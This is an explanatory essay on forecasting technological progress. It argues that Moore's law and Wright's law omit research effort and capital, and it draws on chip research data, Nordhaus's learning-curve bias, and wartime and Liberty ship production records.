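# Exogenous research inputs as the hidden premise of Moore's law, Wright's law and similar trends

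## What the laws of technological progress say and what they leave out

Moore's law and Wright's law are empirical rules for how fast technologies improve or get cheaper. Under Moore's law, a technology's performance rises, or its cost falls, by a constant percentage per year. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production (total output to date). Forecasters use both to plan investment and energy policy, and both have a respectable record. Neither rule includes the research effort behind the improvement as a variable. This omission does little harm while research effort keeps growing much as it did in the period used to fit the trend. But if the technology itself starts to carry out part of the research, as AI systems are beginning to do, the rates fitted to that period may no longer hold.

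### Moore's law

Moore's law originally described the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but beyond some point too many chips come out defective. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest number at the time at 50, reported that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based this trend on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History*. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the following ten years, a rise of several hundredfold but about half of what Moore had forecast.

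Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore traced the roughly 65,000-fold rise in components per chip since 1959 to three causes. Chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had packed the components about 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface. He expected the first two to continue but thought better design could add at most another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This revised rate is the one most people now quote as Moore's law.

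Later authors extended the rule to technologies in general. In symbols,

A(t) = A₀ · exp(g·t),

where A is performance, A₀ its starting value, t the time in years and g the growth rate. A doubling every two years means g ≈ 0.35, or about 41% more each year. For costs, the same equation applies with a negative rate. The pace differs enormously between fields: Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give a range of 3 to 65% a year.

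### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published his rule in 1936. He plotted the cost of airplanes against the number built and found a line that was straight on logarithmic axes. His own version concerned the cumulative average labour cost, as the US Air Force thesis *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* records; most later authors use the cost or price of a unit instead. The equation is

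c = a · Q^(−b),

where c is unit cost, Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b is the experience exponent. When Q doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, equals 1 − 2^(−b). Take b = 0.322, which gives a learning rate of 20%. A product that costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 units will cost $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. Each further step down requires twice as much production as the one before.

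Early studies suggested that costs typically fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues say this figure almost surely came from a biased sample. They estimated Wright's law exponents of 0.07 for wind turbines (a fall of about 5% per doubling), 0.38 for solar modules (23%) and 0.85 for transistors (about 45%).

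The usual explanation for the curve is learning by doing: workers and managers find better methods as they produce more.

### Fitting the lines and testing them

Both laws become straight lines when one takes logarithms. Moore's law becomes ln A = ln A₀ + g·t, and Wright's becomes ln c = ln a − b·ln Q. The forecaster plots the historical data on these axes, fits a line by least squares, reads off the slope and extends the line. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe this as the standard procedure of trend extrapolation and note that its success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Doubts about the curve go back at least to Asher (1956), who examined in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* whether aircraft costs really followed a straight line on logarithmic grids.

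A line that fits past data well can still forecast badly, so the more serious tests use hindcasting. The researcher picks a past year, fits the line to the data available by then, forecasts the following years and compares the forecasts with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared how well six formulas forecast progress in 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law came close behind, doing somewhat worse at long horizons. For all the formulas they ranked, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each additional year of horizon. They left the sixth formula, which combined time and cumulative production, out of the ranking because it fitted the past well but forecast badly. They took this as a sign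 of how hard it is to separate learning from outside sources of change. With both possible causes in one equation, the data could not be used to estimate reliably how much each had contributed.

Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested Moore's law more closely in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals the previous year's plus a constant μ and a random shock. Shocks therefore accumulate, so an unusually bad year raises expected costs in every later year. They estimated μ as the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last observations in the window. From 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data.

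Their theory predicts how fast such forecasts deteriorate. Measured against the technology's own yearly noise, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the horizon in years and m the number of yearly changes used to fit the slope. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen, the second from error in the estimated slope. The real errors grew in this way, although they were about twice as large as the simplest model predicted until the two researchers allowed one year's shock to carry over into the next. Beyond 11 years there was also some sign of bias, with actual progress slightly slower than forecast.

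The forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond fitted the slope to longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they should if each technology's slope stays constant over time. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. On this basis, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The selection leaves out technologies that did not improve, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. Even a long record of improvement can end, and forecasts that extrapolate it will then be wrong. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, show that the cost of building American coal plants fell for almost seven decades, from 1902 to 1970, and then rose for twenty years, at least in part because of pollution controls.

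Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws directly, using 51 products drawn largely from the same collection. They gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. The errors were highly correlated, and when one law predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too. For solar modules, the central forecasts were practically identical, a fall of about 12% a year under either law. They attribute the near tie to production usually growing at a steady exponential rate, which makes a forecast based on cumulative production much like one based on time. The matter is not entirely settled, because an earlier study by Alberth had found Wright's law vastly superior.

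The three hindcasting studies share most of their data, and one researcher, Doyne Farmer, took part in all of them, so they are not fully independent. They are still good evidence that a fitted slope tends to persist when conditions stay the same, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the source of research changes, because their forecasts did not test that case.

### The missing term

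Moore's law relates progress to time, and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. Neither equation includes engineers, laboratories or research budgets. Moore wrote that overcoming the defects that limited chip production required no fundamental research: "Only the engineering effort is needed." His trend line omits that effort, which grew steeply in semiconductors over the following decades.

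Researchers know about this omission. Nagy and colleagues point out that Moore's law makes progress depend on time rather than on controllable factors such as research and development, and that in Wright's law cumulative production serves as a proxy for the effort invested. Farmer and Lafond expected data on research spending or patents to improve on their simple method. Lafond and colleagues list research among the important factors that the experience curve omits, and add that nobody has firmly established that production causes the fall in cost. Causation may partly run the other way, since lower prices increase demand and therefore production.

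Economists have terms for this kind of problem, which a café can illustrate. Suppose the café's daily sales of iced coffee rise by 20 cups each week in spring, because the temperature rises by two degrees a week and each extra degree sells ten more cups a day. Temperature is an *exogenous* input, because nothing that happens in the café affects it. The 20 cups a week is a *reduced-form parameter*, a fitted number that mixes several causes. The ten cups per degree is a *structural parameter*, which describes one causal relation and should hold when other things change. When the temperature levels off in July, the weekly increase drops to zero, but an extra degree would still sell ten more cups a day. A parameter that stays the same when the input behaves differently has *invariance*. If the owner spends part of the takings on advertising, that advertising is an *endogenous* input, because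 its quantity depends on the sales it is supposed to increase.

Research effort, R, takes the place of temperature in the case of technology. It combines the labour, equipment and computing devoted to improvement. Let r, the returns to research, be the long-run percentage gain in the technology for each one per cent rise in R. Then, in the long run,

g = r × (growth rate of R).

As a hypothetical example, performance would improve by about 35% a year if research effort grew by 7% a year with returns of 5, or if it grew by 14% a year with returns of 2.5. A forecaster who plots only performance against time can't distinguish these cases, and so can't predict how the rate of improvement would change if research effort grew faster or slower.

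The exponent in Wright's law has the same weakness. In the estimates by Lafond and colleagues, milk has an exponent of 2.6. Taken literally, this means that each doubling of all the milk ever produced would cut the cost of milk by five sixths. Dairy farmers are unlikely to learn so much faster than chip makers. The exponent is large because a modest improvement in the measure of progress, about 2% a year, is divided by very slow growth in milk production, less than 1% a year.

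### The argument in four steps

The argument resembles one Robert Lucas made in economics, that relationships fitted under one policy regime need not hold under another.

1. **The fitted slopes depend on how research effort grew.** Technologies that kept the same slope while their research effort accelerated or stalled would count against this.
2. **In the fitting period, that growth did not depend on the technology measured.** The premise fails if better chips, for example, brought in the money or supplied the design tools for the next round of chip research.
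3. **AI makes research effort depend on the technology.** This would be wrong if AI systems added little to effective research, or if the pace depended on something they cannot supply.
4. **Therefore the fitted parameters cease to be valid.** A parameter that turned out to be invariant would escape this conclusion.

Basnet and Magee's model is a serious alternative to the first step. In it, exponential improvement comes from inventors combining existing ideas, and technologies improve at different rates because their components interact to different degrees and their performance scales differently with design variables such as size. Much of the slope would then depend on the technology itself. The two explanations are partly compatible, because somebody has to do the combining, and these physical properties could determine r while the growth of research effort determines the rest.

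The second and third steps both concern the feedback share s, the percentage rise in research effort caused by a one per cent improvement in the technology. The argument assumes that s used to be zero and that AI makes it positive. If s was already positive, the old slopes include some feedback, and AI changes the strength of that feedback instead of introducing it. The fitted slopes could still fail to predict future progress in that case, but the change from the past would be less sharp.

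A parameter can stop being valid long before anyone could notice. Farmer and Lafond's formula and solar estimates imply that a ten-year forecast of module prices has a standard error of roughly a factor of two in either direction. If the yearly fall in price went from 10% to 15%, the price after ten years would still be within that range.

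## The research effort behind Moore's law

The argument begins with the claim that the slope of a Moore's law trend depends on how fast research effort grew during the years used to fit it. Computer chips are a good test of this claim because economists have estimated how much research effort went into them. Relating those estimates to the slope requires an equation that links effort to progress.

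### The idea production function

Growth economists call this equation an *idea production function*. It gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the level the technology has already reached. The form below follows Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, with a constant θ added to set the units:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β).

A is the technology's performance, for instance the number of transistors on a chip, and R is research effort. θ is the growth rate that one unit of effort produces when A equals 1. The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises when more people work on the problem at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as the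 technology improves. If λ is 1 and performance has risen tenfold, maintaining the old growth rate takes about 1.6 times the original effort with β at 0.2, and ten times with β at 1.

If β were zero, a team of constant size could keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. Many models of economic growth, including Paul Romer's 1990 model, assume this. If β is above zero, a constant team still makes progress, but its growth rate falls, and research effort must rise to keep the trend line straight on logarithmic axes. The slope of that line can be derived in three steps.

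1. Write g_A for the growth rate of A and take logarithms of both sides: ln g_A = ln θ + λ·ln R − β·ln A.
2. Differentiate with respect to time. The constant θ drops out, and ln R changes at the growth rate of effort, g_R. So the rate of change of ln g_A equals λ·g_R − β·g_A.
3. On a steady exponential, g_A stays the same, so the left side is zero and g_A = λ·g_R/β.

This is the earlier formula for the slope, with the returns to research, r, equal to λ/β. When A and R each grow at a constant rate, economists call it *balanced growth*. The second step also shows that g_A returns to λ·g_R/β after a disturbance. When g_A is above that rate, the right side is negative and growth slows, and when it is below, growth speeds up.

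A single rise in effort changes the slope only temporarily. If chip firms doubled their research in one year and then let it grow at the old rate, performance would improve faster at first. The slope would then drift back to its old value, leaving the technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached.

### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated the research effort behind Moore's law from 1971 to 2014. They collected data on the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers around the world, and divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They call the result the effective number of researchers. It is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although firms also spend research money on equipment and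 materials.

They divided research spending by wages because the question is whether a constant number of people can sustain exponential growth. Dividing by consumer prices would have counted the same team as more effort whenever its pay rose faster than prices. Dividing by wages also adjusts for talent to some extent, since a less able researcher earns less and so adds less to the total.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues assumed that transistor counts doubled every two years, which is steady growth of 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the period. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year on average. Because they held the growth rate fixed, the whole fall comes from the rise in effort. The journal version (2020) keeps the main result, that doubling chip density takes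 more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

With λ at 1, research productivity in the equation is θ·A^(−β), which falls by β% for each 1% rise in A. Productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2, and the returns to research are about 5.

These data cannot determine λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 as a benchmark and note that economists have reached no consensus on its value. If λ were 0.75, β would be 0.15, but r would still be about 5, because on a steady trend r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

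The choice of firms matters more. The table gives their alternative measures of effort, with the values of β and r that follow if λ is 1 and density grows by 35% a year.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates count half | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
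| Broad, conglomerates count half | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The narrow measures weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% by 2010. The broad measure counts all research at specialist chip firms and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. The Intel figures are the least informative about the industry, because in 1971 Intel was a very young firm with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Without them, r is between about 4.6 and 7.3.

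### Why chips improved faster than corn

Bloom and colleagues made similar estimates for other fields, and chips have the lowest positive β of all. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth stayed level or declined, which gives a β of 3.4. Across publicly traded US firms, β is between 0.9 and 1.8, depending on the measure of growth.

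From 1969 to 2009, research on more productive corn seed grew by 7.8% a year, slightly faster than chip research. Yet yields of the four crops studied grew by only about 1.5% a year. Faster growth in effort therefore cannot explain why chips improved more than twenty times as fast as corn. The difference lies in the returns to research, which are about 5 for chips and 0.14 for corn seed. This fits Basnet and Magee's model. For a given technology, growth in effort determines whether the trend can continue at its old slope.

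When Bloom and colleagues included research on crop protection, research productivity in cotton rose by 1.3% a year, which implies a negative β. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication increased until the mid-1980s and then declined. They conclude that, at least in some areas, ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later, so a single β for a field's whole history is an approximation.

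### If effort had stayed at its starting level

The equation also allows one to calculate what would have happened without the growth in effort. Suppose that chip firms had kept the same effective number of researchers from the start. Set A to 1 in the first year and write g0 for the growth rate in that year. With R constant, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = g0 · A^(−β).

Multiplying both sides by A^β shows that A^β rises by the same amount, β·g0, every year. It starts at 1, so after t years it equals 1 + β·g0·t, and

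A(t) = (1 + β·g0·t)^(1/β).

With g0 = 0.35 and β = 0.2, this is (1 + 0.07·t)^5.

| Years | Effort grows by 7% a year | Effort stays constant | Growth rate by then with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33-fold | 14-fold | 21% a year |
| 20 | 1,100-fold | 80-fold | 15% a year |
| 40 | 1.2 million-fold | 790-fold | 9% a year |

If the number of engineers had stayed the same, their work would have kept improving chips, but the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to more than three after a decade and nearly five after two decades. The shortfall would have built up slowly, and after ten years the industry would have been only about two and a half years behind the steady trend.

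The result depends on β. Constant effort gives a 17-fold improvement after ten years with the narrow measure's value of 0.14, and a ninefold improvement with the Intel figure of 0.39, both well below 33. Lowering λ to 0.75 makes less difference, raising the ten-year figure from 14 to 17. The example also assumes that chip research received no help from progress in other fields. Such help could have kept some of the trend going.

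### Criticisms of the estimates

A reanalysis on the blog Nintil tested whether the result came from an odd mix of firms. Intel dominates the spending data, and many of the other companies never made leading processors. The reanalysis therefore counted only TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and the equipment makers, and found that effort rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. That is growth of about 10% a year, which would put β near 0.3. Nintil treats the result as agreeing with the narrow estimate of an eightfold rise, but that estimate covers 43 years rather than 20.

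Deflating by consumer prices instead of wages gave an 8.3-fold rise, according to the same post. The post's own inflation figure of 55.5% would make the rise nearly tenfold, so changing the deflator does not support the claim that research productivity stayed constant. The use of American wages for firms in Taiwan and Europe remains a weakness.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, raise a more basic problem with how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues count each idea as a fixed percentage improvement. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would imply that research productivity had risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort.

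The two results are consistent. In the idea production function with λ at 1, the number of transistors each researcher adds is proportional to A^(1−β). With β near 0.2, this number rises steeply as chips improve, even while the percentage gain per researcher falls. Moore's law describes percentage growth, so the percentage gain is the relevant measure for its slope. Guzey and colleagues agree that the form of an idea does not affect whether a constant number of researchers can generate constant exponential growth.

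They also argue that the 18-fold figure is fragile, and make the rise disappear in four steps:

- The narrow measure reduces the rise from 18-fold to eightfold.
- If half the remaining semiconductor research now serves other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is fourfold.
- If the most gifted engineers have left for software, so that the typical chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, effective effort has not risen at all.
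- If ageing, bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to produce ideas and put them to use, effective effort has halved.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the required number of researchers really stayed constant. Only the first step uses chip industry data. The last step offers a reason why researchers became less productive but doesn't address how many there were.

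The step about talent deserves more weight because pay may follow ability only loosely. In 1976, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates, according to Guzey and colleagues. If chip firms lost many engineers of his calibre, dividing their spending by wages would overstate the growth in effective effort. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone believes that the effective number of equally able researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

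If β were zero, the growth rate would equal θ·R^λ, where R is research effort. Constant effort would then be enough to continue the trend, but if λ were 1, doubling the effort would permanently double the slope. The slope would depend on the level of effort instead of its growth, and a forecast that ignored effort could be just as wrong.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether ideas have become harder to find. They matched patents with US firms over 45 years and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose from 1977 to 2017. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken, while growth from other sources declined. They conclude that slow economic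 growth is hard to blame on a lack of ideas.

Their data cover the whole economy, and a patent is not a fixed step in chip density. Firms could get more patents per dollar but fewer doublings per dollar if each doubling required more patents. Their other objection, that economists can always choose a β that makes the equation fit, is harder to answer. For chips, the figure of 0.2 is a ratio between one growth rate of effort and one growth rate of density, and any other pair of growth rates would also have given a ratio. Calculating it assumes that the equation is right, so the figure is not independent evidence for the equation.

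Research productivity might, for example, have fallen by 6.8% a year because institutions deteriorated, regardless of how advanced chips had become. Constant effort would then have produced a 13-fold improvement after ten years and a 46-fold one after twenty, compared with 14-fold and 80-fold in the original calculation. The cause of the decline hardly affects the result over a decade, but it matters much more over longer periods, because under this assumption the total improvement from constant effort would never exceed about 170-fold.

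### Time or effort

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues dispute the role of effort. In a 2016 study, Magee and others compared technical performance with the number of patents over time and found that performance kept improving exponentially even when the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, take this to suggest that Moore's law is independent of "effort" variables such as patent counts, which earlier research had linked to research spending.

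If they are right, the first step of the argument fails. But a trend can look exponential even when effort does not grow exponentially, because growth responds slowly to effort. With the baseline figures for chips and λ at 1, a small gap between the actual growth rate and its balanced value takes about ten years to halve.

Suppose chip research had grown linearly, adding 10% of its starting level each year. The growth rate of research effort would then have fallen from 10% a year to 3.3% after twenty years. With β at 0.2, chips would have improved 36-fold in ten years and about 790-fold in twenty, compared with 33-fold and 1,100-fold on the steady trend. Average growth over the twenty years would have been 33% a year instead of 35%. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in noisy data, even though research effort drives all of the progress in this example.

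Patents are also a loose measure of effort. Fort and colleagues estimate that a firm's patents rise much less than proportionally with its research spending. Singh and colleagues themselves cite two studies that found that research and development is important to technical progress.

Singh and colleagues also estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and found that these rates had little to do with how many patents a technology had. The idea production function leads to the same expectation when β is above zero, because the slope then depends on the growth of effort and on r, so a large field need not improve faster than a small one. The finding is therefore evidence mainly against the case in which β is zero. That evidence is modest, since Singh and colleagues derived most of the rates from patent citations instead of measuring performance.

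Even perfect data on effort might not settle the question if effort grew smoothly. Suppose that progress has two sources:

ln A = constant + a·t + b·ln R.

The term a·t is progress that comes with time whatever the chip firms do, for instance from materials science, and b is the return to their own research. If effort grows by a steady 7% a year, ln R also rises in a straight line over time, and the slope of the trend is a + 0.07·b. We can estimate only this total, 0.35, from the data. Each row of the following table fits the past perfectly.

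| a | b | Long-run slope if effort stops growing | Long-run slope if effort grows by 14% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.175 | 2.5 | 17.5% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 70% |

Statisticians call this problem collinearity, and Nagy and colleagues had similar trouble with their formula combining time and cumulative production. Research budgets fluctuate, which in principle helps to separate the two causes. But if the effects of research effort take a decade to appear in full, a cut that lasts a year or two barely changes the trend. A convincing test would need effort to deviate from its long-run path for much longer, and for reasons unrelated to progress in chips.

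Bloom and colleagues point out that help from other fields cannot explain the fall in research productivity they found, because it would make chip researchers look more productive. They are right, but this does not show that a is zero, since outside help could have supplied part of the 35% throughout.

The firms' research spending is some evidence for a large b. They increased their research effort many times over, which would have been strange if the doublings would have happened over time regardless. Competition could explain part of this spending, because a firm may spend a great deal to make an improvement before its rivals even if the industry would have made it anyway.

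## The research and capital hidden in Wright's law

Wright's law looks less exposed to this problem than Moore's law because it relates cost to how much firms have produced, not just to time. A firm that produces more usually also buys more machines and pays for more research, so the production figures may already reflect some of the capital and research that the law leaves out. But the fitted exponent then combines the effects of practice, capital and research. It will predict future costs only while capital and research keep the same relation to production as in the fitting period.

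### Why the data seldom separate the two laws

Production often grows exponentially, and Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law then coincide. Write g_Q for the growth rate of cumulative production, so that Q = Q₀·exp(g_Q·t), where Q₀ is the starting value. Substituting this into Wright's equation, c = a·Q^(−b), gives

c = a·Q₀^(−b) · exp(−b·g_Q·t).

This is Moore's law, with cost falling at the rate b·g_Q. With an exponent of 0.4 and cumulative production growing by 10% a year, cost falls by 4% a year. The logarithm of cost is then a straight line when plotted against either time or the logarithm of cumulative production.

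Lafond and colleagues, in their study of 51 products, derived the expected forecast errors of Moore's and Wright's laws and found that, even with noise, they are equal when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Irregular growth would help distinguish the laws by showing whether costs follow production or time. But cumulative production adds up many years of output, which smooths out the good and bad years. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives a formula for this smoothing. If production grows by about 10% a year, the random changes in cumulative production are less than a quarter as large as those in production itself.

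A close fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that production lowers costs. Any steady cause of falling costs would produce the same straight line.

### Nordhaus's biased exponent

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out how far such data can mislead. The Yale economist added a second cause of falling costs to Wright's law:

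c = a · Q^(−b) · exp(−h·t).

Here b is the true effect of experience, and h is the rate at which costs fall for all other reasons. Nordhaus includes research and development in h, along with knowledge from other industries, economies of scale and fundamental inventions.

In this equation, cost falls at the rate b·g_Q + h. A forecaster who fits Wright's law without the second term attributes the whole fall to production and divides it by g_Q. The result is

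fitted exponent = b + h/g_Q.

Suppose that the experience exponent b is 0.1, that cost falls by h = 3% a year for reasons other than experience, and that cumulative production grows by 10% a year. Experience then lowers cost by 1% a year, so the total fall is 4%. Fitting Wright's law to these data gives an exponent of 0.4, which means a learning rate of 24% per doubling, although the true effect of experience is only 7%. The fitted exponent predicts cost correctly while cumulative production continues to grow by 10% a year, but its predictions are wrong once that growth rate changes.

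| Growth of cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost, fitted law | Yearly fall in cost, true | Cost of a $100 product after ten years, fitted | Same, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3.5% | $82 | $70 |
| 10% | 4% | 4% | $67 | $67 |
| 20% | 8% | 5% | $45 | $61 |

A government that subsidised the product to double the growth of production would see costs fall less than Wright's law predicts. Nordhaus warns of this problem in climate policy models, which choose energy technologies partly by their learning rates. If these rates are too high, the models underestimate the full cost of producing more and favour the technologies whose rates are most overestimated.

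The bias, h/g_Q, is largest where production grows slowly, as it does for milk.

Nordhaus found that adding a time trend to the regression, the obvious remedy, made the estimates less plausible. For American business outside farming from 1948 to 2007, cumulative output alone gave an exponent of 0.28. With a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.15, a fall in cost of 77% per doubling. Productivity rose by only about 1% a year, so for that exponent to be right, other causes would have had to push costs up steeply every year. Nordhaus then estimated exponents for 34 industries, and only four lay in the plausible range between 0 and 0.5. The estimates with and without a time trend had a correlation of only 0.009.

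These tests show that we cannot use smooth data from six decades of growth to tell how large the effect of experience is, not that the effect is small. The effect of research effort on chips is uncertain for the same reason, because research effort also grew smoothly.

### Lower prices also raise production

Causation can also run from price to production. Nordhaus adds this to the model with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. Let z be the growth in demand that would occur at a constant price, for instance because population and incomes grow. If price falls in line with cost, the two equations are

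fall in cost = b·g_Q + h,

g_Q = z + ε × (fall in cost).

Solving them together and dividing the fall in cost by g_Q gives

fitted exponent = (h + b·z) / (z + ε·h).

Nordhaus assumes a price elasticity of demand of 1, demand growth of 4% a year independent of price, and an exogenous fall in cost, h, of 1% a year. If experience has no effect on cost, the fitted exponent is still 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13%. If the true exponent is 0.25, the fitted one is 0.4.

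In an extreme case, experience has no effect and demand grows only because the price falls. Both b and z are then zero, and the fitted exponent equals 1/ε. With an elasticity of 2.5, a forecaster would again find an exponent of 0.4 and a learning rate of 24%. This learning rate would depend only on how buyers respond to prices and would not measure how factories improve.

In this model, reverse causation distorts the exponent only if something other than experience is also lowering costs, and research is an obvious candidate. If h is zero, the formula gives b whatever the elasticity. The economist Peter Thompson found a similar problem in noisy data. In a 2012 simulation, which Lafond and colleagues describe in their review, he made costs depend only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next. When demand was elastic, the standard regression still produced an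 apparent effect of experience.

### War production as a natural experiment

Separating the causes requires a period when something other than price determined production, and when production did not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found both conditions in the American war economy of the 1940s. The armed forces ordered what they needed for battle, largely regardless of cost. Their orders rose steeply, levelled off and fell, so cumulative production no longer grew at a steady rate.

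Ford, for example, began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 cars a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell throughout, following a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes.

The three researchers assembled three sets of wartime data and estimated the exponent for each with and without a time trend. The time trend captures progress that did not depend on how much of a particular product the factories had made.

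| Data | Exponent without time trend | Exponent with time trend | Share of cost fall attributed to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.25 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.10 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven supply branches | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its earlier version did, that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. Adding time to the regression also changed the exponents in the direction Nordhaus predicted. In the two datasets on costs and prices, the exponent fell by nearly half.

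The first dataset gives the firmest support for an effect of experience. The contract prices are much weaker evidence, because the effect disappeared when the researchers allowed each supply branch its own time trend. For each of the 523 products, they had only one early and one late cost figure. They also had to estimate how much of each product the factories had made before the war, and different assumptions often gave time a larger role. They judge that time's share could not plausibly exceed about 70%.

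Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research data for individual products, which is the main limitation of their study for the question of hidden research. Federal research grew very fast during the war. If accumulated research lowered costs, it probably inflated the estimated effects of both time and production, since it grew with both. They doubt that it did so by much, because military research often aimed at better weapons instead of cheaper ones. But they say explicitly that their measure of experience includes anything that tends to grow with a product's output, including research. Their even split is between causes that follow a product's output and causes that don't, so practice on the factory floor may account for much less than half of the fall in costs.

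### The Liberty ships

The exponent in Wright's law can include the effects of added capital as well as research. The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years, and labour productivity in these yards rose by about 40% a year over three years. In 1965, Leonard Rapping estimated that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output went with an increase of 11 to 34% in what the same labour and capital could produce. The result was no weaker when he included calendar time. Robert Lucas, the economist behind the critique of fitted relationships, praised "the cleanness of the experiment" and called the Liberty ships the best evidence he knew on the subject.

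*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) argues that the experiment was less clean than it looked. Rapping had no figures for capital, so he used the number of building berths in each yard, which hardly changed. Thompson found the investment records of Calship, a yard in Los Angeles. Its berths and first production facilities accounted for only about a third of the money the government eventually authorised. The government approved another $2.8 million for prefabrication and welding after Calship had begun 19 ships, and $1.9 million for cranes and welding equipment after it had begun 50. These additions let workers assemble larger sections away from the berths. Calship's first Liberty ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, and its last took 475,000.

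Both the number of ships and the value of the equipment rose steadily, so a regression that included ships but not equipment would attribute the effects of both to the ships. Thompson called cumulative output "an excellent proxy for the capital stock".

Thompson also found that yards began their first ships before finishing their own facilities, and that low labour productivity on the first dozen or so ships may explain half of the later improvement. Quality suffered too, with more than a tenth of the fleet developing fractures, which he traces to poor supervision and to bonuses that encouraged fast but defective welding.

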